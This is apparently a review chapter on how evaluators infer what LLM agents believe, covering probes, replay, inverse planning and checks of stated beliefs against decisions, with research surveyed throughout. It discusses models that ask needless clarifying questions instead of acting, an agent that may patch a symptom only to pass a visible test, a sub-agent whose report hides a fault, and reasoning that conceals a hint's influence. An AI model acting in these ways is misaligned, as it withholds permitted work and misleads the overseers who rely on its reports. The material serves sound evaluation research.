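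Moore and colleagues describe their questions as out-of-band, meaning that the questions don't enter the normal flow of messages. But they also report that the pediatrician's diagnostic actions diverged when they changed only the belief question. A question that stays outside the run can't affect those actions, so either something from the questioning got into the doctors' contexts or the actions differed by chance. Chance is less likely if the software was reusing stored replies in both cases, because identical prompts would have returned identical actions.

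Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, used imagined continuations to test whether the harness affects what an agent believes. They gave one model the same coding tasks and starting record under six harnesses. The reference harness showed everything, while some of the others blocked risky commands or cut back on resource-intensive checks. The model then forecast the run step by step, without executing any actions. At each step it reported the state of the task, the likely kind of failure, the constraints, some numeric forecasts and a recommended action.

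Their measure of the difference between two final reports is a weighted sum of five distances, each between 0 and 1:

$$D = 0.30\,D_{\text{state}} + 0.15\,D_{\text{failure}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{constraints}} + 0.25\,D_{\text{numbers}} + 0.05\,D_{\text{action}}.$$

In the main test, with eight small tasks and three random seeds, $D$ was between 0.39 and 0.48 for every comparison with the reference harness. About 0.30 of that was nearly constant, because the constraint and action terms were almost always near their maximum. The action term counts any difference in the first eight tokens of a standardised action as complete disagreement, so it partly measures wording. The other three terms, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gave 0.13 to 0.26. It is hard to tell how much of that the harness caused, because the main comparisons don't include two forecasts under the same harness with different seeds.

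The recommended actions fell into different broad categories in 60% of pairs where the reports differed most on those three terms, and in 28% of pairs where the reports differed least. Both figures come from the same forecasts, which Yi and Song didn't check against what would really have happened.

No question reached a live run in this design. Within the forecast, however, each reported belief joined the context for the next one, so the agent had already stated seven beliefs when it reported its eighth. The later reports are therefore subject to the same effects as in-line answers. The harness also needs to be restored if the model's reports depend on it at all.

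### The copy answers from a different state

Questioning a copy leaves the original run undisturbed, but the question can still affect the answer because it is in the copy's context. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how large this effect is in *Don't Ask*.

They generated 100 conversations of ten turns with each of eight open-weight models, which had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Another model played the user. After every turn, they added a question to a copy of the conversation, such as how happy the model was right now from 0 to 9, and then discarded both the question and the answer. Later turns contained no trace of either. They calculated the rating from the model's probabilities $p_t(i)$ for the ten digits:

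$$r_t = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p_t(i).$$

The ratings covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each of these, they also built a probe from the model's activations. They had the model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad, for example, and took the scaled difference between the average activations as a direction. An activation's position along that direction is its probe score. When they pushed activations along each direction, a judge model noticed the expected change in the replies more often than chance in all 32 combinations of model and state. (They take no position on whether models have experiences.)

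They averaged the probe's readings over the model's last reply before the question, then read the probe again at the single token where the answer begins. Because an average over a reply could differ from a single-token reading regardless of the question, they added a control, the reading at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation. This reading comes from the same position in a message as the one after the question, and only the preceding user message differs.

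The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with that control. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation between the control and the reading after the question was only 0.12, so much of what normally carries over from one turn to the next was lost.

The ratings were much more closely related to the probe scores taken after the question than to those taken before it. For each standard deviation of the probe score, ratings differed by 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations before the question and by 0.09 to 0.33 after it, depending on the state. Among the combinations with a significant positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for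 the same states fell.

A question about the length of the previous reply moved the probes by the same median of 3.1 standard deviations, so the mention of feelings can't explain the shift. All the questions demanded a single digit, and a probe trained on ordinary sentences may give unusual readings when the model is about to write one. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge a related problem, that a probe reading taken after the question may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. So a shift of 3.1 standard deviations doesn't necessarily mean that anything like a mood changed that much. But however one interprets the shift, the link between the rating and the earlier state is still weak.

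The models apparently use the probe directions when they produce a rating. Pushing the activations along the matching direction while the model answered changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. In the two models where the researchers also tried 20 random directions, half of the probe directions had a larger effect than any random one. But the models don't use the directions very selectively, since a rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

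In language models of this kind, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so a question added at the end leaves the earlier activations unchanged. The model can still use them when it answers. Martorell and Bianchi looked for signs that the models did this and found no strong evidence.

Copies may answer questions about an agent's task more reliably. A copy asked which file is at fault can look back at the relevant words in the error output, whereas no earlier line records how happy the model is. The models also couldn't reason before giving a rating, and the experiment didn't test task beliefs or the largest models. Among the models tested, the shift was slightly smaller in larger ones, but the link between the rating and the earlier state didn't improve. The copies also weren't exact, because the researchers generated most conversations through an online service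 but measured them on local versions of the models compressed to 4 bits.

### Reading activations instead

An evaluator who has the model's weights can read the activations from the original run without asking the model anything. They don't need to have been recorded live. Later text can't change earlier activations, so running the saved tokens through the same model reproduces them, apart from small numerical differences. Outside evaluators of closed models can't do this because they don't have the weights.

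Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested such readings in a case where they could calculate the right belief exactly. They gave six open-weight models long sequences of letters from artificial processes. Each process moves between hidden states and emits a letter at every move. Someone who knows the process and sees the letters $x_1, \dots, x_t$ should give the hidden states these probabilities:

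$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_t)}}{\eta_0\,T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_t)}\,\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta_0$ holds the probabilities before any letter appears, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move that emits the letter $x$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The models received only the letters. The researchers trained linear probes to recover $\eta_t$ from activations at some positions late in each sequence and tested them at others. At the best layer, the probes achieved an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99 across 40 processes, where 1 means perfect recovery. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs scored very low. Because different beliefs can imply the same forecast of the next letter, a harder test checked whether the activations contained more than the model's forecast. The probes recovered as much extra information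 as the theory predicted, and none in the family of processes where belief and forecast are equivalent.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that the probes had found. Predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's when they inserted the correct belief, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. The predictions therefore depended partly on this information.

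An agent's task has no such formula. To train a probe for the belief that parser.py is at fault, an evaluator needs labeled examples, and the labels determine what the probe detects. If the evaluator labels examples by which file was actually at fault, the probe will detect what the evidence supports, which can differ from what the agent believes. Evaluators are often most interested in the cases where the two differ.

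### When a probe reads the prompt

Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so a probe meant to show whether the agent blames parser.py might score well merely by detecting whether the error output mentions parser.py.

Zavattari and colleagues show how serious this can be. Their agent receives a short request, such as to ship the draft for Sam, and a workspace with three items, and must either act on an item or ask a clarifying question. Each request is paired with two workspaces, one in which a single item fits and one that makes the request ambiguous. The failure they study is asking when only one item fits. Four of their five models did this 84% to 90% of the time, and the fifth did it 36% of the time.

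Just before a model answered, their probes predicted almost perfectly whether it would ask. The probes were measured by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case of asking than to a random case of acting. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the probes came close to 1.0 in every model. The researchers also trained a baseline without the activations, using the words of the prompt and features such as the target's position and the items' attributes. On Qwen, one of the five models, its AUC was 0.93 to 0.99.

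The high baseline makes sense because the models always chose their most probable output, so the prompt determined the decision. Anything that extracts enough information from the prompt can predict it. Without such a baseline for comparison, a probe score near 1.0 is very weak evidence about the model's internal decision.

The researchers used other controls to catch simpler mistakes. Probes trained on shuffled labels had to perform at chance. Both versions of a request had to be in the training data or both in the test data. The researchers also tried the ambiguity probe at a token before the two versions differ, where any success would have revealed a bug. None of these controls would have caught a probe that simply reads the prompt, and the researchers conclude that decoding a decision isn't a finding by itself.

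### Replaying a step with one element changed

An evaluator can test whether something influenced the agent's choice by restoring the run to an earlier step, changing one element and letting copies continue from there. In the invented run, some copies could get the original error output and others a version that mentions only date.py. If both groups open date.py equally often, the mention of parser.py had little effect on that choice. The same test works on a line of the agent's notes. The changed text has to be plausible, or the agent may react to its oddity.

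Zavattari and colleagues changed activations rather than text. They replayed saved prompts on which a model had asked unnecessarily, and altered one activation at the last token before its answer. If $h$ is the activation and $d$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, the change is

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot d)\,d.$$

This sets the position along $d$ to a chosen value $c$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ unchanged. They tried two values of $c$. The milder was $\mu_{\text{act}}$, the average position in cases where the model acted. The stronger was $2\mu_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{ask}}$, which goes past $\mu_{\text{act}}$ by the full gap between the averages for acting and asking.

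The stronger change turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed at most 1 case in 74, but that test used only the milder change and hardly moved the activations, so the comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. With the milder change, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth, which is still well above the random directions but far from complete control.

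As another control, the researchers built a direction from the difference between instructions to always ask and instructions to never ask. On Qwen, at the milder setting, it changed 5 of 74 cases, while the probe's direction changed 15. On gemma, it changed all 76, while the probe's direction changed 9. A direction that changes replies may therefore control their form without representing anything about the request.

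They also ran the test on a belief. A separate probe read whether the request was ambiguous, and in four of the five models it gave nearly the same "unambiguous" reading whether the model asked a question or acted. They tested the effect of changing this reading in two models. Pushing it further towards "unambiguous" removed at most 1 of 74 questions in one model and none of 76 in the other. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" in cases where the models had acted produced no questions in 13 cases and 1 in 12, though these samples are small.

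In the paper's interpretation, these models know the request is clear and ask anyway. Under the behavioural definition of belief used here, it is less certain that they know this, because they don't act as they would if they took the request to be clear. The probe found accurate information about the request, but the replays suggest that this information had little effect on whether the models asked or acted.

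## Inferring beliefs from what the agent does

An evaluator who has only a log, with no activations to read and no saved state to restore, can still reason backwards from what the agent did. For the invented run, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent acts in ways that would serve its goal if what it takes to be true were true.
2. Its goal is to repair the program.
3. Editing date.py would serve that goal if date.py were at fault, and would do little for it if parser.py were.
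4. So the agent probably takes date.py to be at fault.

People usually reason this way about each other without trouble, but with an AI agent every step needs checking. The agent may have no beliefs, or may have them and not act on them. It may want something other than a repair, and the edit may make sense for a reason nobody listed. The probability of the conclusion also depends on how probable it was before taking the edit into account.

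### Whether there are beliefs to infer

Some people would reject the argument at step 1 because they think a language model takes nothing to be true. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper warned of people's tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" (quoted in an ACM Queue essay). In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a more detailed version of this doubt, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a printing press, which passes on information without creating any. A model's claim that some date code is faulty would then be no more evidence of a belief than the same claim in a library book.

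Lederman and Mahowald partly defend the view, since even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on. But they argue that the view has trouble when a model seems to refer to something new, because no earlier author referred to that thing. An agent that creates a file, names it and mentions it ten steps later may raise the same difficulty.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different answer, known as interpretationism. In the summary by Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who writes about what he calls LLM psychology, something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a roughly rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. What it is made of doesn't matter. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a clock is very predictable but asking what it believes doesn't help us predict it better.

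Attributing a belief to an agent is useful only if it helps an evaluator predict what else the agent will do, beyond redescribing what it has already done. For example, if an agent edits date.py after a test fails, "it believes date.py is at fault" would have to let the evaluator predict that the agent will go back to date.py when the test fails again, and will point a colleague to the same file.

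A common complaint about interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to attribute, because some bizarre mixture of beliefs and desires will fit any behaviour. Wilder accepts this and concludes that we need a standard of rationality, meaning some account of what a sensible agent would believe and do in the circumstances. But judged by such a standard, an agent that has ordinary beliefs and reasons badly from them may appear to hold strange ones.

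Other philosophers think a belief requires something inside the system that represents the claim. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. A system can meet one of these two criteria without meeting the other. In Zavattari and colleagues' experiments, the models that asked needless questions carried accurate information about whether a request was ambiguous, but changing that information hardly affected what they did. Such information is of little use for predicting the agent's next action, but it is more useful to someone who worries about what the agent might do with it later.

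Evaluators can use the argument without settling this dispute. A sceptic can read "believes that date.py is at fault" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, and further runs will show whether that pattern exists.

### Whether agents act on what they take to be true

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a 9-by-9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the agent received the whole grid but no record of earlier steps. The researchers analysed 3,194 steps from 200 runs.

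They used probes on the model's activations to estimate its belief $q$, a probability for each possible state of the game. They then fitted a model to the agent's own moves to estimate how much it valued each state, $g$. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $T(s,a)$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\,[g(T(s,a))].$$

$R$ is the expected value the agent loses by taking $a$ instead of the best action under its estimated belief. It averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act immediately and 0.268 when they let it reason first. The agent's actions therefore seem to fit its beliefs better after reasoning, though still not perfectly.

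The size of the improvement is doubtful. Before reasoning, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions in unfamiliar states, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. After reasoning, it predicted 45.2%. The probes also became less precise, with their accuracy at finding the agent's exact cell falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. A vaguer belief tends to make all four actions look about equally good, which can shrink $R$ even if the agent hasn't improved.

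In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction. Because there are only three cases and they were selected, they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

Okcu and colleagues also cut the model's reasoning short at many points, forced a choice of action, and asked separately about the current state of the game. The preferred action changed 682 times. In only 14 of those cases, at least one of six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong. Beliefs may still have played a part in the other changes. The model could see the whole grid from the start, so it had little to learn about the current state, but it may have changed its preference by working out where each move would lead.

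In the argument about date.py, a single action is therefore modest evidence of a belief, especially if the agent acted without reasoning. Any calculation has to allow for actions that don't fit the agent's beliefs.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from beliefs and goals and arrives at actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people understand each other by running this process in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied the idea to beliefs and desires together. With Bayes' rule, the inference is

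$$P(\text{belief, goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief, goal}) \times P(\text{belief, goal}).$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would take the observed actions. The second is the prior, the probability of that belief and goal together before the observer sees the actions. $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the observer divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

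*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a fuller version that includes what the agent can see. In one example, a student is looking for lunch from one of three food trucks. He sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck parked there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

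For a single action $A$, their model is

$$P(B, D, O, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\;P(B_1 \mid O, B_0)\;P(O \mid S)\;P(B_0, D, S).$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $O$ is what the agent observes, $D$ is its desires, and $B$ is its beliefs, with $B_0$ held before observing and $B_1$ after. $O$ is unusually easy to determine for a software agent because a complete log contains every word the agent could have read, while an observer of the student has to work out what was in his line of sight. But the log doesn't establish what the agent concluded from those words, so $P(B_1 \mid O, B_0)$ is still a guess.

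The model allows for imperfect rationality by giving each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected utility to the agent. When $\beta$ is large, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when $\beta$ is zero, it acts at random.

Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios and rated the agent's beliefs and desires. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version of the model in which the agent's beliefs were always true, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A simple rule based on the agent's direction of movement matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did (0.77), but matched their desire ratings less well (0.62).

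These figures measure agreement with human observers. The agent was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs, so the results are evidence about how people interpret behaviour, not about whether their interpretations are correct. Baker and colleagues also set aside five further scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, whereas an evaluator can't set aside the steps of a log that make no sense.

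### The invented run, in numbers

Suppose the agent has one of two beliefs, that date.py is at fault or that parser.py is, and one of two goals, to fix the bug or only to make the visible test pass. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%. The evaluator then needs a likelihood for the edit to date.py at step 5:

| Belief | Goal | Likelihood of the edit | Probability after the edit | Likelihood of running the full suite | Probability after both |
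| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| date.py | Fix the bug | 0.6 | 36.4% | 0.8 | 66.7% |
| date.py | Pass the test | 0.6 | 36.4% | 0.2 | 16.7% |
| parser.py | Fix the bug | 0.05 | 3.0% | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| parser.py | Pass the test | 0.4 | 24.2% | 0.2 | 11.1% |

The likelihoods are assumptions. An agent that believes the bug is in parser.py and wants to fix it would hardly ever edit date.py instead, so the likelihood of that edit is 0.05. If it has the same belief but only wants the test to pass, it might well patch date.py to hide the symptom, so the likelihood is 0.4.

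Since the priors are equal, they cancel, and the probability that the agent blames date.py is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6}{0.6 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.4} = \frac{1.2}{1.65} \approx 73\%.$$

At step 7, the agent runs the full test suite. An agent that wants a proper repair has a reason to check that it hasn't broken anything else, while an agent that only wants one test to pass could have stopped. The likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, whichever file the agent blames. Multiplying them in gives

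$$\frac{0.48 + 0.12}{0.48 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.08} = \frac{0.60}{0.72} \approx 83\%.$$

The suite run raises the probability that the agent blames date.py by ten points, although on its own it would leave that probability at 50%. Given the edit, the agent is 92% likely to blame date.py if it wants to fix the bug, but only 60% likely if it just wants the test to pass. The suite run raises the probability that the agent wants a real fix from 39% to 72%, which gives the 92% figure more weight.

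This is why an observer can't infer the belief first and the goal afterwards. Someone who kept only "73% date.py, 39% real fix" after step 5, and not the table, couldn't work out the 83%. They would use the suite run to revise the goal and leave the belief at 73%.

What an evaluator can infer about the agent's goal also depends on what the agent believed. In the table, the chance that the agent only wanted to pass the test is 28% at the end of the run. If the evaluator learned that the agent had blamed parser.py all along, that chance would be 67% given the same actions.

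The priors matter as much as the likelihoods. Using equal priors leaves out the agent's note that parser.py is at fault, though how much such a note should count is a separate question. Together, the edit and the test suite run favour date.py by five to one. An evaluator who started with odds of three to one for parser.py would then give date.py a probability of 63%, and one who started with odds of five to one for parser.py would give it 50%.

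### Where the likelihoods come from

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a trade-off in inverse planning. The method has explicit variables for beliefs and desires, so questions about changing one of them are well defined, according to the paper. But somebody has to specify by hand how the world works, what the agent values and how likely each action is, and the results can get worse if real behaviour breaks those assumptions.

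A language model can take the place of a hand-written likelihood. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what a human partner is trying to build. A language model predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the human did. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the model predicts people.

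Evaluators of software agents can also estimate likelihoods by replaying the run. They could start a hundred copies from step 2 with an error message that clearly points to parser.py, tell them that their only goal is to make the visible test pass, and count how many edit date.py. If 40 do, the 0.4 in the table has some basis. This method still assumes that the evidence produced the intended belief, and that an agent told to pursue a goal behaves like one that adopted it unprompted.

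Two beliefs are also too few for most real tasks. The agent might blame both files, or neither, or be unsure. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) studied people deciding whether to flee a wildfire. These people hold several beliefs at once, such as that their home is in danger and that they might get hurt, and the beliefs can strengthen or weaken each other. $K$ yes/no beliefs have $2^K$ combinations, so ten beliefs give 1,024.

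When there are many combinations, the evaluator usually wants the probability of one statement rather than of one row. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) presents a model that scores combinations of goals, beliefs and plans. The model translates an English statement about belief into logic and uses the scored combinations to compute the statement's probability. Adding the two date.py rows in the table is a small version of this calculation.

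A model that learns a yes/no belief from actions alone, without labelled examples, can learn it backwards. Swapping the meanings of yes and no can leave the likelihood of the actions unchanged, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the model could predict evacuations well while its variable for "my home is in danger" meant the opposite. Chen and colleagues use word meanings learned by a language model to determine which value means yes.

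### Checking stated beliefs against decisions

Inverse planning requires a guess about the agent's goal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that doesn't, provided the evaluator also has the agent's stated belief. They gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer couldn't affect the second, they asked the models to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

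They assume only that the agent is roughly rational. Given evidence $x$, it chooses the probabilities $\lambda_a$ of its actions to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(\lambda),$$

where $\theta$ is the patient's true condition, $u$ is any utility function that makes the belief matter to the choice, and $C$ is a penalty that allows for randomness and other departures from the best choice. The utility may depend on the action and the true condition but not directly on the evidence. Without that restriction, some utility function would justify any pattern of decisions, and the agent would need no beliefs at all.

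Two consequences follow, whatever the utility function is. First, the stated probability has to include everything the model's decisions reveal about the patient. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions use information that the 30% leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices have to shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

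The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of whether the stated probability contained all the relevant information. Adding the decision to a statistical model that already had the stated probability reduced its squared error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for each of the others. The confidence interval for this reduction was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations.

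Rounding may explain part of the failure. If a model rounds every probability between 26% and 34% to 30%, its decisions can still reflect differences that its answers hide, without really conflicting with those answers. Models also did better on the other test. By the researchers' statistic, choices shifted in the right direction at every change in nine combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, but Llama violated even the weaker version on fever.

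Passing both tests would show that, on these patients, a model behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the belief the model states. It would not prove that the model itself holds that belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass both tests, and that an agent whose answers and decisions are both random would pass the first.

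Medical data come with a true diagnosis but not with a correct belief for the model to hold at each step of a longer task. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which a player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where that piece was. The software logged the truth. These are the results for captures on squares to which a model had given a probability of more than half:

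| Model | Correct captures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 4 of 10 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |

Flash-Lite got none of 22 right in a first batch and one of 40 in a second, which is unlikely to be chance. The other samples are too small to rank the models. Even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state didn't reliably beat spreading probability evenly over the opponent's pieces, so it isn't clear that any player could have done well, and the mistake was being confident at all.

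Joshi argues that this is more than general overconfidence, because 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error in the first batch came from its high-confidence captures. That argument is weaker than it looks because the score squares the errors. A wrong claim at 70% adds 49 times as much error as one at 10%, so any overconfident model would get most of its error from high-confidence claims. Another benchmark of 15 models also ranked Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated.

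A false belief can still guide action, so the 1 in 62 figure doesn't measure whether Flash-Lite acted on its stated beliefs. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two candidate squares, and 73.6% of those captures were on a square it hadn't named, about the rate expected if its captures were unrelated to its stated beliefs. But players capture pieces for many reasons. In one game, the model gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, took a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there. An evaluator who inferred its belief from that capture would have wrongly concluded that it knew where the royal piece was.

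*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared what models expect people to do with what the models do when they play those people. The test was the trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a stranger. The stranger receives triple that amount and returns as much as they like. Three models from 2024 ranked groups, such as age bands, by how trusting they expected each group to be, and then played the game as 50 invented characters.

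A rank correlation of 1 means the expected order matched the observed one, and −1 means it was reversed. The median over nine traits was 0.80 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the question included the rules of the game, the medians were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40, so more context didn't help. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, since averages are unsteady when 50 characters are split into several groups.

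The researchers also put the models' own stated beliefs into the role-playing prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. If an evaluator asks for a belief and leaves the answer in the context, that answer may cause the consistency the evaluator then finds. In most cases, the models also predicted their own transfers less accurately the further ahead they looked, up to six rounds.

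These beliefs are about groups of people, and a model can hold one without applying it to a particular character. The belief that parser.py is at fault bears much more directly on the action it should affect. Rutström and Wilcox found that beliefs inferred from people's past play can predict their moves better than their stated beliefs do, but none of these studies gives a general answer for agents.

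Disagreement between an agent's stated beliefs and its actions needs a baseline, because the stated beliefs can also change when the question is repeated. Joshi cites a study of another game in which asking again about the same frozen state changed the answer 34.8% of the time. If an agent's actions contradict its stated belief a third of the time in such a setting, they may match that belief about as often as a second statement would.

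### A habit that looks like a belief

The agent may have opened date.py because the failing test is about due dates and it always starts with the file whose name matches the test. If so, it would have made the edit whatever it believed. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) makes this kind of explanation precise by describing an agent's behaviour as a short program of scripts and conventions, without assuming that the agent plans towards a goal. A language model proposes candidate programs, and Bayesian inference weighs them against the observed actions. The action a program predicts gets probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share the remaining $\varepsilon$.

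The earlier calculation can include a habit as another hypothesis. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent follows the matching-name rule, and that the rule leads it to edit date.py 90% of the time whichever belief it holds. The probability of the date.py belief, based on the edit alone, is then 65% instead of 73%. If a habit is as likely as a plan, the probability is 57%.

An agent can also act partly from habit and partly from belief. Yamin and colleagues' definition of a roughly rational agent includes one that weighs expected utility against departing from a default policy. Such an agent mostly follows its default, but its choices shift a little as its beliefs change. An evaluator can test for this by changing the evidence while keeping the cue for the habit. For example, the evaluator could replay the run from step 2 with an error message that points clearly to parser.py, in a test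 that is still about due dates. If the agent still opens date.py first in nearly every copy, it is following the name.

### A file the agent never opened

The invented agent never opens parser.py, but this may not show that it thought the file was fine. In Baker and colleagues' example, when a student goes straight to the Korean truck without looking behind the building, neither people nor the model can infer much about which truck he thought was there. They can infer much more when he goes to look and then comes back.

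An omission is evidence for one belief over another only to the extent that the first belief makes the omission more likely. Suppose an agent that blames parser.py would leave that file unopened in 10% of runs, and an agent that blames date.py would leave it unopened in 70%. Then the omission favours the belief that date.py is at fault by seven to one. If the harness barred the agent from opening parser.py, both figures would be 100%, and the omission would not be evidence for either belief. An omission after step 6 is weaker evidence because the test passes by then, so an agent with either belief has less reason to open another file.

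Treating the omission as separate evidence can also count the same choice twice. The agent edited date.py instead of parser.py, and the likelihood of that edit already includes much of the evidence from the omission. The evaluator has to ask how often an agent with each belief would leave parser.py unopened, given that it edited date.py. Otherwise the evaluator could draw almost unlimited evidence from a log, since any run leaves thousands of files untouched.

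### A belief that never affects an action

The agent might believe that a contractor wrote date.py. If nothing in the task depends on who wrote it, the agent would behave the same with or without that belief. The log is then equally likely either way, so however long it is, it doesn't change the probability that the agent holds the belief.

The agent may still have the belief under the behavioural definition, which concerns situations where the claim matters. The evaluator can create such a situation, for instance by telling a copy of the agent to notify whoever wrote each file it changed and seeing whom it contacts. In Okcu and colleagues' blocked moves, by contrast, the claim did matter and the model still walked into the wall. An action like that counts against the belief, although one case could be a slip.

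### Sub-agents with different beliefs

Some agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context. Suppose one sub-agent read the error output and wrote the note about parser.py, and another edited date.py without seeing the note. That would explain the apparent contradiction in the run, because each sub-agent acted sensibly on the information it had.

If the first sub-agent's behaviour favours parser.py by five to one and the second's favours date.py by five to one, pooling their actions gives even odds. An evaluator who did this would mistake two agents with fairly firm, opposite views for one undecided agent.

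Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. The model with its whole context is the natural choice for explaining a step in a run, because the next output depends on that context. A claim about what the model believes in general needs evidence from many contexts, and may be wrong if the model acts differently under different prompts.

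Messages between agents make it harder to infer what each one believes. A sub-agent might find a fault in parser.py but report only that it has "reviewed parser.py". The main agent might take this to mean that the file is fine and choose its next edit without knowing about the fault. To infer what the main agent believed, the evaluator has to reconstruct the context it had at that step, including the exact wording of the report.

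## What the agent's reasoning text and notes are evidence of

The agent in the invented example wrote in its notes that parser.py was at fault, then edited date.py. The calculations so far have left that note out, because a written claim can be anything from a step the agent depended on to a remark it never used again.

Working text is text that a later step of the run uses, such as a calculation whose result goes into the next command or a to-do list that the agent rereads. Reporting text, such as a final summary for the user, describes the run to somebody. The same sentence can be both. For example, an agent might write a progress log for its user and reread it an hour later, after losing the early part of its context.

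An agent's working text is better evidence of its beliefs than its final summary, because later steps in the run depend on the working text but not on the summary. Suppose an agent works out in its reasoning that an invoice is due on 31 March and copies that date into a test. A wrong date would make the test wrong, so an agent that wants a correct test has a reason to write the date it believes is right.

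An agent's reasoning text and notes don't directly show its beliefs or goals. An agent may write down a guess to test it, or repeat a claim from its instructions. It also writes down only part of what went into a decision.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the reasoning and answers of 12 open-weight models that write the two separately. Young gave the models exam questions with misleading hints and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the reasoning.

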